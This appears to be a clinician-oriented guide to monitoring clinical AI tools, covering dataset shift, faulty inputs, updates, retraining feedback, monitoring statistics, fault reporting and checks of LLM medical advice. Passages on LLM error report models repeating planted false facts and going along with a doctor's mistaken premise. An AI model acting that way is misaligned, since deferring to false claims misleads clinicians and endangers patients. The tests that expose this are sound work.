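Most models calculate a score for anyone whose data arrive in the right format. The invented sepsis score is not intended for maternity care, but it will still score a woman in labour if the hospital's software sends it her data. Labour often raises both pulse and lactate, so she could be given a risk of 23% and set off an alert. A patient with a rare metabolic disease that keeps lactate permanently high would be scored at 6% when well, instead of less than 1%, and any cause of a fast pulse would set off an alert.

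Scores that are too low are more dangerous than scores that are too high. Beta blockers slow the pulse, so a septic patient who takes them might have a raised lactate but a pulse of only 95. The score would be 6% instead of 23%, and no alert would appear.

Objects and marks in an image can cause similar trouble. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists situations in which clinical models stop working properly. Its supplement gives the evidence, including a test of a commercial melanoma detector on the same skin lesions before and after someone marked them with a surgical pen. The detector's specificity differed by up to 40% depending on the marker.

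These results look the same on the screen as sound ones, so the clinician has to compare the patient with the tool's stated intended use and ask whether pregnancy, a drug, an implant or a rare disease affects one of the inputs. If so, it is safest to assess the patient as if the tool had given no result. Finlayson and colleagues also ask clinicians to tell the hospital's AI committee about patients unlike those their service usually sees, so the committee can check whether anyone has tested the tool on such patients.

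### Wrong, late and missing inputs

If a nurse enters a weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms, a tool that recommends 15 mg of a drug per kilogram will suggest 2,310 mg instead of about 1,050 mg. The clinician may notice that the dose is unusually high or that a score has jumped while the patient looks the same. The clinician can then open the list of inputs, check their values and times, correct any error and see whether the output changes.

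A missing input is harder to notice because it can stop a tool from raising alerts. The invented sepsis score treats a missing lactate as normal. If the laboratory's analyser breaks down overnight, even a patient with a fast pulse and a fever will reach only 8%. The tool could not raise any new alerts until the results came back, and staff might assume it was a quiet night. When a laboratory or computer system is down, staff should not treat a lack of alerts as evidence that patients are well.

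Renaming an input can have the same effect for much longer. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at the Mayo Clinic, where a radiology team maintains 17 image tools it developed. One tool processes MRI scans to map nerve fibres in the brain. When the description attached to these scans changed, the hospital's software no longer recognised them, and the number of scans processed each week fell to zero. The team noticed this from a weekly count. Before it began systematic monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results.

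A change in codes or software can also alter the inputs without removing them. When American health care moved to a new set of diagnosis codes, one in six diagnostic categories immediately became at least 20% more or less common, according to a study of insurance claims that Finlayson and colleagues cite. They also describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate when a hospital switched its data software. The new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently, and the model worked again after researchers changed how it processed them.

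### When patients, equipment or practice change

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. The best-known example involved the first Epic sepsis model at the University of Michigan. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses complained of too many sepsis alerts and the hospital switched them off. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee responsible, explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, because many patients now had a fever caused by a virus.

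Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the same model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% in the three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% in the three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker. But if the only change had been the loss of patients without alerts, the share would have risen to just 14%. The number of alerts also increased, from 953 to 1,363 a day.

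This supports the nurses' complaint about the number of alerts but doesn't show that the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, so the alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues point out that even correct alerts might have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. Switching the alerts off was reasonable whether or not the model had become less accurate.

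Finlayson and colleagues group the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. The examples below come from their letter and its supplement; the last column suggests what staff might see.

| What changed | Example | What staff might notice |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory test | A more sensitive troponin test is positive in many conditions besides heart attack | High scores in patients without a heart attack |
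| The patients | A city hospital takes over rural practices | Scores that make less sense for the new patients |
| Treatment | More people take statins | Fewer heart attacks than the tool predicts |
| Ordering habits | A standard set of orders now includes a test that doctors used to order only when worried | Higher scores in patients who are no sicker |
| Payment rules | New billing codes lead hospitals to record more sepsis | More recorded cases, with a lower death rate |

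Clinicians can watch for repeated disagreement between the tool and their own judgement, and consider whether anything in their practice has recently changed. One surprising score means little, but five in a week are worth reporting if all are too high and all are in patients with the same new condition.

Slow shifts are much harder to see from the bedside. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, fitted to intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case than before and produced seven more false positives. A doctor who saw these patients over several weeks could not notice the difference.

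A new type of scanner caused the other well-documented fault at the Mayo Clinic. The tool involved outlines the arteries of the head and neck on CT scans, and specialists correct the outlines before making three-dimensional images. The developers had built it with scans from conventional machines, but the hospital then introduced photon-counting scanners, which can produce larger images with thinner slices. On these scans the tool often produced no outline, and specialists had to draw the arteries themselves, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19. The tool sometimes ran for over an hour before it failed, so waiting for it was slower than working without it.

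Staff reported these failures one at a time, and Cook and colleagues write that each seemed unique. The cause became clear only when the team reviewed a year of cases together and compared scanners, image sizes and slice thickness. The team then stopped sending the tool large or very thinly sliced images and began work on a new model. These failures were obvious because no outline appeared, and a plausible but wrong outline would have been more dangerous.

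### Software updates

A vendor may change the model, its threshold or how it reads the record without users hearing about it. An update to the record system can also change the model's output by accident if it redefines a variable the model uses. Staff may notice that alerts became more or less frequent on a particular date, or that similar patients now get different results. They should record the date and the version number, if the screen shows one, and ask the informatics team what changed.

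A hospital can keep a fixed set of invented patients and run them through the tool before and after every update. For example, if a patient with a fast pulse, a raised lactate and no fever scored 23% before the update, the same patient should score 23% after it. If the score changes, someone needs to explain why before the new version goes live. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that each update have a documented version, a named person who approves it and a plan for returning to the old version. These steps are especially useful for tools built on large language models, because developers revise those models often.

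Even an announced update can change a device a great deal. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The device had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries before that change, and at least 100 more by the time of the investigation. The reports describe at least 10 injured people, and most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's position.

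Nobody has confirmed these reports, and it's unclear from them whether machine learning caused the errors. Surgeons may also have used the device more often after 2021, which alone would produce more reports. The current owner says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show that the update made the device less safe.

### Retraining on patients whom the tool helped

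Developers often deal with dataset shift by refitting the model to recent patients. This can go wrong if the tool has changed how those patients were treated.

Suppose that 23 of every 100 patients with a fast pulse and a raised lactate develop sepsis without early treatment. The tool estimates their risk at 23% and raises an alert, doctors treat them early, and only 10 develop sepsis. The vendor then refits the model to these records. The new version estimates the risk for such patients at 10%, which is below the threshold, so alerts for them stop. If doctors go back to treating them late, the rate will return to 23 in 100, which is 13 more cases than with early treatment. The next refit would then bring the alerts back.

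Feedback can also raise a model's risk estimates. If the outcome label is a billing code for sepsis, and alerts remind staff to record the condition, more patients like those who set off alerts will have the code. A model refitted to these records will estimate a higher risk for such patients, even if they are no sicker than before.

When doctors adopt a new treatment, Finlayson and colleagues suggest retraining the tool on data collected after the change. That works if patients receive the treatment whatever the tool shows, but not if they receive it because of the tool. Either can be true of statins, since many but not all doctors use a risk score to decide who should take them.

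On the ward, the warning sign is that, soon after the vendor announces an improved version, alerts stop for a kind of patient who used to trigger them. A clinician can ask which years the new training data cover and whether the developer recorded which patients had received an alert and early treatment. The hospital can run both versions on the same patients and have a doctor review any that only the old version flags. *High Time for Pathology AI* also advises finding the cause of a problem before deciding to retrain the model.

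### What to monitor

Alert rate is the quickest measure because it doesn't require knowing patients' outcomes. In the study of 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% in the week of the first COVID-19 case to 11%, 15% and 21% in the following three weeks. In the first of those weeks, the number of alerts fell slightly because there were fewer patients, so a hospital needs to track both the number and the share. At the Mayo Clinic, a sudden rise in the use of one tool's results led the team to a new user who was accepting them by mistake while working with another tool.

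Measuring PPV takes longer because someone has to check which alerts were correct. Ideally the same people do this each month, using the same definition of a correct alert and without seeing the earlier figures. The hospital should also recheck calibration, and it needs all these results by patient group, along with the share of missing inputs.

Finding missed cases takes a deliberate search. If software reports chest X-rays as normal and no radiologist looks at them, there is no radiologist's report for the usual comparison. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of these X-rays.

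### A monthly check and its uncertainty

Suppose the invented sepsis score runs in a hospital with 1,000 admissions a month. Based on the original test, the hospital can expect about 130 alerts and 50 sepsis cases a month, with a PPV of 27%. If only chance causes variation, the number of alerts will fall between about 109 and 151 in 19 months out of 20, so a month with 170 alerts needs another explanation.

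This month, 27 of 130 alerts are correct instead of the expected 35, so PPV appears to have fallen from 27% to 21%. With so few alerts, the true figure could plausibly be from 15% to 29%, so the tool may be working as well as before. If the same thing happens for three months in a row, 81 of 390 alerts are correct. PPV is still 21%, but the plausible range narrows to 17–25%, and chance is no longer a good explanation for the drop.

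The number of cases the hospital needs depends on the size of the fall. The table gives rough numbers for an 80% chance of detecting each fall at the usual 5% significance level.

| Fall to be detected | Cases needed | Time at this hospital |
|---|---|---|
| PPV from 27% to 13.5% | 75 alerts | 2 to 3 weeks |
| PPV from 27% to 20% | 300 alerts | Over 2 months |
| Sensitivity from 70% to 60% | 170 patients with sepsis | 3 to 4 months |
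| The same fall in sensitivity among transplant patients | 170 transplant patients with sepsis | About 14 years |

The last row is based on an assumed rate of one transplant patient with sepsis a month. A hospital can't wait 14 years, so for small groups it has to pool data with other hospitals or have a doctor review every missed case.

Running totals can make small, repeated drops in performance easier to see. In the example, the shortfall in correct alerts is 8 after one month, 16 after two and 24 after three. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists CUSUM control charts, which are based on this idea, among the methods researchers have tried. A long-term average can make a decline harder to see. At the Mayo Clinic, the artery tool's monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024 while its running average stayed below 5%.

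Checking more often and in more groups also produces more false alarms. A hospital that tests 10 groups for a fall in PPV every month can expect about three apparent falls a year even if nothing is wrong. Even a real fall doesn't prove that the model is at fault, because PPV also falls when sepsis becomes rarer or when early treatment prevents it.

### Who should do the monitoring

Ward staff can notice odd results and check a sample of alerts, but they can't assemble the figures alone. Finlayson and colleagues give this job to a committee that includes clinicians and technical staff. At the Mayo Clinic, technical staff get automated messages about failures every day, the team reviews usage and data changes every week, and users give feedback every year. Many hospitals could not afford such a team. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*,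 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their tools after introducing them in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift.

Someone also needs the power to act on the results. In a talk reported in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety organisation ECRI, urged hospitals to decide who has this authority before they introduce a tool. One person might be able to override one of the tool's results immediately, while others decide whether to suspend the tool across a unit and when it is safe to restart. Agreeing beforehand on the figures that would trigger a suspension helps prevent a busy committee from repeatedly postponing the decision.

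### Reporting a suspected fault

The first report should go to the hospital's informatics team or AI committee, which can check whether other patients are affected and switch the tool off. A useful report includes:

- the time, the ward and the tool's version number;
- the output, preferably as a screenshot, and the inputs the tool used;
- what the clinician expected, and why;
- what happened to the patient, including whether someone caught the error in time.

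The inputs may change within minutes, so the screenshot is worth taking before anyone corrects them. Finlayson and colleagues say the committee should tell the person who reported a problem how it responded. The Mayo Clinic notifies staff once the team has resolved a fault they reported.

If the tool is a medical device, US rules require manufacturers and hospitals to report certain events to the FDA, including deaths and serious injuries. Clinicians can also report voluntarily. ECRI accepts reports of suspected AI errors through its Problem Reporting Network, including errors caught before they reached a patient. Clinicians can use it to report faults outside the hospital even when a tool is not legally a device.

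### Faults that go unreported

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found only 943 reports to the FDA between 2010 and 2023 about the 823 AI devices they studied. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. The researchers warn that these two products aren't necessarily the worst, because their makers may have been more careful about reporting. None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% didn't indicate whether a health professional had made the report.

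*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of 903 AI devices had been recalled by August 2024. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no problem report in the FDA's database and no safety notice from 18 European countries. Some manufacturers may have found the faults themselves, and the researchers may have missed reports that used a different product name. Still, a clinician who searched these sources would have found no warning for about half of the recalled devices.

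A survey by ECRI also suggests that errors are more common than the FDA's database indicates. According to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*, nearly a third of 124 people responsible for quality, safety and compliance had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. The survey was small and did not establish how many of those outputs warranted a report to the FDA.

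Some faults go unreported because they can't be seen in any single case. Babic and colleagues describe a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of disease when only 30 are ill. A doctor who saw just one of those patients could not tell that the device was miscalibrated. A useless tool can also go unreported if doctors ignore it, since few people think to report software whose output they have stopped reading.

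Reports of individual events therefore can't replace regular measurement. In November 2026, Schabacker said that the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but he gave no timetable.

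## Judging advice written by a language model

A hospital can monitor a sepsis score by counting how many of its alerts were correct. Written advice from a large language model (LLM) is harder to classify as correct or incorrect, because one answer can give the right diagnosis, recommend the wrong dose and omit a test the patient needs.

### Which questions still apply

A clinician can still ask what the tool is for, who tested it and on which patients, and whether using it has helped anyone. The trial in Kenyan clinics tried to answer the last question. But two good doctors may write different plans for the same patient, so testers need a list of actions a good plan should include and avoid, rather than a single outcome label.

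An LLM's advice usually doesn't include a risk estimate to calibrate either. If a doctor asks the LLM how sure it is, it will give a percentage, but it generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. The percentage needs the same check as an image tool's confidence score.

The version a clinician is using may also change without notice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) describe a set of test consultations, which they revised in 2026. While they were trying clinical products by hand that spring, one vendor said it was in the middle of an update and asked them to repeat the test.

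An LLM's advice also depends on how the clinician describes the case. A sepsis score uses the same pulse reading whichever clinician is on duty, but an LLM works from a doctor's account, which may include the doctor's own theory. For each test consultation, specialists chose ten changes that should not have affected the recommendations, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Every model scored lower on the changed versions.

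### How a tool searches the literature

An LLM can answer from the patterns it learned in training, but many clinical products first search a database of medical articles. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* explains the usual method and its weaknesses.

The software turns the question into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning. It has already done the same for the articles in its database. It then ranks the articles by cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If the question's vector is (3, 4) and an article's is (4, 3), their similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5), or 0.96 out of 1. The software adds the highest-ranked articles to the question, and the LLM uses them to write an answer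 with citations.

The search can find the wrong papers because it matches articles to the question only by topic. A question about a pregnant woman with a blood clot may bring up trials that excluded pregnant women. The ranking also doesn't account for a study's quality, its publication date or whether later research has contradicted it.

This is a particular problem when new trials overturn an accepted treatment. Doctors used to treat many patients with stable angina, which is chest pain brought on by exertion, by opening their narrowed heart arteries with stents. The COURAGE trial challenged this practice, but for some years afterwards most papers still supported it. Suppose a database holds 40 older papers in favour of stents and 3 newer ones against, all equally similar to the question, and the software picks 10 at random. There is a 44% chance that it picks none of the newer papers.

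Such reversals are not rare. Sensible Medicine cites a count from one year of the New England Journal of Medicine, in which about 13% of the articles making claims about medical practice overturned an accepted practice. It also cites an experiment in which language models' accuracy fell by up to 20% when the retrieved documents contradicted each other. The models tended to blend the conflicting findings into one answer without mentioning the disagreement.

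Vendors can improve the ranking by giving more weight to recent papers, large trials and guidelines. A reader of the article asked OpenEvidence about this and posted the reply. According to the reply, OpenEvidence already did all three and also pointed out disagreements in the literature. That may be true, but an LLM's description of its own search software is weak evidence of how the software works. Doctors can learn more by asking about a practice in their own specialty that newer trials have overturned and checking whether the answer cites those trials.

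Even with the right papers, a model's answer may contain claims that the papers don't support. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, cites a study of medical assessments written by GPT-5 and two older OpenAI models, in which the rate of support from evidence was only 60% to 65%. These are general-purpose models, so a product built around a literature search may do better. Ashoo, a physician, adds that a recommendation can be wrong even when every citation is accurate, because the model has combined the findings badly or applied them to the wrong patient.

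### Error types and how often they occur

Researchers usually call an invented statement a hallucination. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compared 70 consent-form texts written by an LLM with 70 written by physicians for the same treatments. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied summaries of consultations in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. The software company Respan (2026) reports the hallucination rates from that study, and also reports tests in which researchers planted a false fact in a case to see whether the model would accept it. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which four models, including GPT-4o, answered patients' questions.

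| Error | Material | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statement | Consent texts | 27.1% of the LLM's texts, none of the physicians' |
| Invented statement | Consultation summaries | 1.47% |
| Omission | Consent texts | 8.6% of the LLM's texts, 20.0% of the physicians' |
| Omission | Consultation summaries | 3.45% |
| Repeating a planted false fact | Test cases | 53% for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-5 |
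| Unsafe answer | 222 patient questions | 5% to 13%, depending on the model |

If one rate for invented statements is per text and the other is per sentence, the two differ less than they appear to. If each sentence had a 1.47% chance of containing an invented statement, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one. A clinician who hears a low error rate should ask whether the testers counted sentences or whole texts.

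In the consent texts, the LLM's higher rate of invention was statistically significant, but its lower rate of omission was not. In the consultation summaries, 44% of the inventions were major errors, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. A fifth of the inventions were in the plan, the part of the note that leads to orders.

When an LLM agrees with a doctor's mistake, the danger is that its answer seems to confirm what the doctor already believed. If a doctor writes that a patient is allergic to penicillin when the chart records no allergy, the LLM may base its whole antibiotic plan on that error. LLMs are also prone to biases common in human reasoning. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, describes a study in which these biases were often larger in LLMs than in practising doctors.

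A confident tone is harder to measure. The closest evidence comes from a study by Succi and colleagues, published in April 2026, which tested models at several stages of diagnosis. Succi told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the models were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possibilities while the facts were uncertain. A doctor needs that list at the start of a case, and a fluent answer that names one disease doesn't show that others are missing.

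### The NOHARM benchmark

NOHARM is a benchmark, or standard set of test cases. It contains 100 consultations in ten specialties, based on written questions that primary-care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, plus the 1,000 changed versions. Researchers listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). An answer could be wrong by recommending a harmful action or omitting a needed one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

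In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy drug and wanted her next dose in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested giving the dose slowly with medicines to prevent another reaction.

In the main score, a severe error has 24 times the weight of a mild one, and a moderate error has 8 times the weight. Suppose a case has one needed action of severe importance, two of moderate and four of mild, for a total of 44 points. An answer that includes everything except the most important action names six of the seven actions but earns only 20 of the 44 points, or 45%. If it also recommends one moderately harmful action, that adds 8 points of inappropriate advice, so 20 of its 28 points are appropriate, or 71%. These two percentages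 are weighted versions of sensitivity and PPV. The benchmark combines them into a single score by taking their harmonic mean, which here is 56%.

Wu and colleagues focused on 20 LLMs and four clinical products that search the literature. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a doctor who checked only for wrong statements would miss most of them.

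Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases, a higher rate than for any of the LLMs. But doing better than no action is a low standard for patients who could see a doctor, and experts estimated the harm rates by rating written plans, not by recording injuries to patients.

The grading probably exaggerates omissions somewhat. A second LLM checked each answer against the list of actions and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might take for granted. However, the LLM grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The finding differs from that for consultation summaries, where inventions were more often serious. A model summarising a conversation is given the important facts, but one giving advice has to identify what the doctor forgot to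 ask.

Omissions also vary with the subject. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several time-critical scenarios but 4 in one about harm reduction, where the five other models scored 1 or 2. A doctor could have inferred little about the model's advice on harm reduction from a good result in emergencies.

### Which models did best, and whether newer ones are better

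AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) names the four clinical products as OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask, Glass Health and AMBOSS's own LiSA. AMBOSS ranks LiSA first, with a score of 86% and the lowest rate of potential severe harm, 2.9%. But Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in harm rates among the four, so a hospital has little reason to choose between them on this result.

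As a group, the clinical products did better than the leading general LLMs and lost less accuracy when the case description changed. But Wu and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Vishwanath and colleagues in which general LLMs outperformed specialised tools on medical benchmarks, so the question isn't settled. The scores may also depend on how the researchers accessed the products. For the main results, they sent cases directly to the vendors' computers. When they typed a subset of the cases in by hand, as a doctor would, every product tested both ways scored lower. They ran the two sets of tests in different weeks, so updates to the products could explain part of the gap.

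Newer models don't do better on every kind of error. GPT-5 accepted planted false facts more often than the older GPT-4o. In the study of evidence support, GPT-5 was within five percentage points of GPT-3.5, a model several generations older. NOHARM's results are more favourable to recent models. GPT-5.4 was the strongest general LLM in April 2026 when the researchers asked for a short, complete plan, and GPT-5.5 later gave the better answer in the melanoma case.

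Phull (2026), in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, writes that Doximity's product also outperformed the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Phull, who is Doximity's chief medical officer, gives no scores. A clinician who hears that a new model has fixed an old problem can ask which kind of error the vendor measured, because reducing one kind does not guarantee reducing another.

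### Whether physicians notice the errors

Vendors generally expect doctors to catch mistakes, but doctors often miss them. Ashoo describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o during simulated consultations. The clinicians found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when more was at stake for the patient. Experienced doctors might do better, though this study can't show by how much.

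NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial that tested whether errors in a language model's advice would mislead 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group saw advice without errors, while the other saw advice with serious mistakes inserted by the researchers. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025.

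Ashoo reports that physicians shown advice with errors averaged 76% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others averaged 90%. The newsletter AI-Rx gives 73.3% and 84.9%, a gap of 11.6 percentage points, but also describes a gap of 14 points, so one pair of figures probably includes a statistical adjustment. Only three of the six cases contained errors. If both groups scored the same on the other three, the physicians shown errors must have scored about 28 points lower on the cases that contained them.

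Every participant in the trial had taken the course, so with no untrained group for comparison, the trial can't support Ashoo's conclusion that training made no difference. It does show that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the advice were not enough to protect these doctors from wrong advice. The sample was small, and researchers who insert errors deliberately may choose more convincing ones than a model would usually make.

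Students may gain even less from an LLM's explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve them compared with no explanation.

Doctors can also make mistakes by not following good advice. Wu and colleagues asked 101 US doctors to write plans for six NOHARM cases each. The doctors could use GPT-5.4 for two cases, any resource they liked for another two, and no AI for the last two. Their plans were better when AI was available, but they often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and they scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

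These physicians' plans, combined with all of GPT-5.4's suggestions, would have scored higher than either alone. The physicians and the model tended to miss different things, which is a reason to compare an LLM's answer with one's own plan instead of choosing between them. However, the score rewards complete plans, and a doctor may have good reasons to spare a patient some of the suggested tests.

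### How to check an answer

None of these studies tested the whole procedure below. Researchers have tested changes to prompts and software that resemble some of its steps, but much of it is only sensible advice.

**It is safer to describe the case neutrally.** A doctor who suspects a clot in the lung can list the symptoms, examination findings and test results, including those that don't fit, and ask what could explain them, rather than asking, "Which blood thinner should I give for this clot?" If the answer changes when the doctor's theory is removed from the question, the theory was influencing the answer. The results on planted facts and reworded cases support this step, but they come from tests of models, not of doctors who rephrase their questions. In the tests that Respan describes, a one-line instruction intended to reduce errors lowered the average error rate from 65.9% to 44.2%,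 which is still far too high.

Clinicians also have reason to form an opinion before reading the model's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an LLM when they saw its explanation first.

**A doctor can check the advice by opening the cited source.** Ashoo separates this into three checks: whether the source exists and contains the claim, whether the model has interpreted it correctly, and whether the recommendation follows from all the evidence and suits this patient. The first takes a minute or two. The others can take as long as doing the research without an LLM, so a busy doctor can start with the claim that would change the treatment. Sensible Medicine suggests checking the dates as well, since an answer that cites papers from 2011 and none from the last two years may leave out newer evidence that reversed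 the earlier findings.

This advice is untested. In the Pakistani trial, doctors had access to standard medical references, and the errors still lowered their scores. This suggests that access isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether doctors who opened the references did better.

**Clinicians can ask the model what would change its answer.** For example, a doctor can ask which missing test result would make the recommended treatment wrong. A reader of the Sensible Medicine article suggests asking which recent studies contradict the conclusion. Clinicians still need to check the reply, because the same model writes it.

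Wang and colleagues tested a tool that does something similar for complex lung cancer. In one case, a patient with a suspected recurrence also had scarred lungs and needed oxygen all the time. The tool put cautious radiotherapy first, listed the scans, tissue sample and lung assessments that could change this choice, and gave a gentler option in case the results were bad. When physicians used the tool, their plans scored about 9 points out of 100 higher on treatment options and their conditions than when they searched the same reference material. This supports asking what a recommendation depends on, but some of the researchers worked for the tool's developer, and the study did not test whether a follow-up question to an ordinary chatbot has the same effect.

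**Checking for what is missing** is probably the most important step, since most severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. Before asking the model, a doctor can write a short list of dangerous diagnoses to exclude, tests, treatment, drugs to stop, follow-up and reasons the patient should return, then compare it with the answer.

Asking the LLM for a complete plan is one of the few steps researchers have tested directly. It improved the general LLMs on NOHARM but made the clinical products worse, perhaps because their vendors had already given them detailed instructions. A second opinion from another model can also help. Models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when reviewing a different model's answer than when reviewing their own, though the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review. None of these experiments tested whether a doctor's own list catches more omissions.

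A dose recommended by an LLM needs an independent check. A doctor can look up the drug in the hospital's formulary or ask a pharmacist, then redo the arithmetic. If the LLM recommends 300 mg for a 60 kg patient, the doctor needs to confirm that the correct dose is 5 mg per kilogram and that this figure applies to someone with that patient's kidney function. Asking the same LLM again is not an independent check.

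This too is advice, but it has indirect support. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT on real questions about drug treatment. The chatbot's answers were also more than twice as long, with a median of 186 words compared with 77, which can make a wrong number harder to spot. Evaluators recognised nearly all the chatbot's answers as AI-written, but knowing that an answer came from AI doesn't show a reader which part of it is wrong.

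### When the tool prepares an order

Some tools also prepare a prescription or test order for the clinician to approve. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides clinical tools into five levels of autonomy. An A0 tool gives information, an A1 tool gives advice, and an A2 tool prepares an action that a person must approve before it takes effect. An A3 tool can act within set limits without approval for each case, and an A4 tool manages care and adapts as it goes. The same product can be at different levels for different tasks.

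For A2 tools, Liu and Liu require explicit, informed approval of each case. Approving ten unread orders with one click would not meet that standard. They also want hospitals to record which actions each tool may take and under what conditions, and to withdraw that permission when the conditions no longer hold. Their scheme is a proposal, and they call for independent tests of whether different people would classify the same tool the same way.

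When an LLM prepares an order as well as giving advice, the clinician has to check both. Suppose an LLM correctly advises stopping a blood thinner two days before a procedure and restarting it the day after, but the order it prepares only stops the drug. A doctor who read the advice and clicked "approve" would leave the patient unprotected against clots. Before signing, the doctor should confirm the patient, drug, dose, route, and start and end dates, and check how the order will affect the patient's current treatment.

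## Deciding whether to follow or override a recommendation

A clinician who disagrees with a tool can err by following it when it is wrong or overriding it when it is right. The tool's average accuracy offers some guidance, but the clinician has to decide about one patient, often within minutes.

### A procedure for the bedside

Suppose a 70-year-old man on a general ward had a bowel operation two days ago. His pulse is 112, he has no fever, and his abdomen hurts. A sepsis alert appears on his chart and recommends blood cultures and antibiotics. His doctor could work through the seven steps below. Researchers have studied some of these steps separately but have not tested them together as a method.

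1. **Form a view first.** The doctor examines the man before opening the details of the alert, and estimates his risk of sepsis at 10%. If she read the score first, she would find it hard to say what she would have thought without it.
2. **Check that the patient fits the intended use.** This tool covers adults on general wards, so he does. If he were in intensive care, she would carry on as if there had been no alert.
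3. **Check the inputs.** The pulse is correct and ten minutes old, but nobody has measured his lactate since yesterday. Checking takes seconds, and a wrong or outdated value can explain the disagreement at once.
4. **Ask what the tool cannot know.** The tool has no information about the man's pain, which could explain the fast pulse, or about how ill he looks. Such facts are the best grounds for an override. An override is harder to justify if the doctor has only the same facts as the tool and weighs them differently.
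5. **Weigh the cost of each error.** Blood cultures do little harm, so she would take them at any risk above 5%. She thinks that leaving sepsis untreated is four times as harmful as giving needless antibiotics, so her treatment threshold for antibiotics is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.
6. **Decide, and set a time to look again.** She doesn't have to accept or reject the whole recommendation. For example, she can take the cultures, measure lactate and hold the antibiotics until the result arrives.
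7. **Record the reason.** The night doctor can then see why the man isn't on antibiotics.

Staff couldn't check recommendations this thoroughly for 50 flagged patients a day. If the recommended action takes little effort and is easy to reverse, such as repeating a set of vital signs, doing it is quicker than debating it. If the patient is in shock, treatment comes before these checks.

### Combining two opinions

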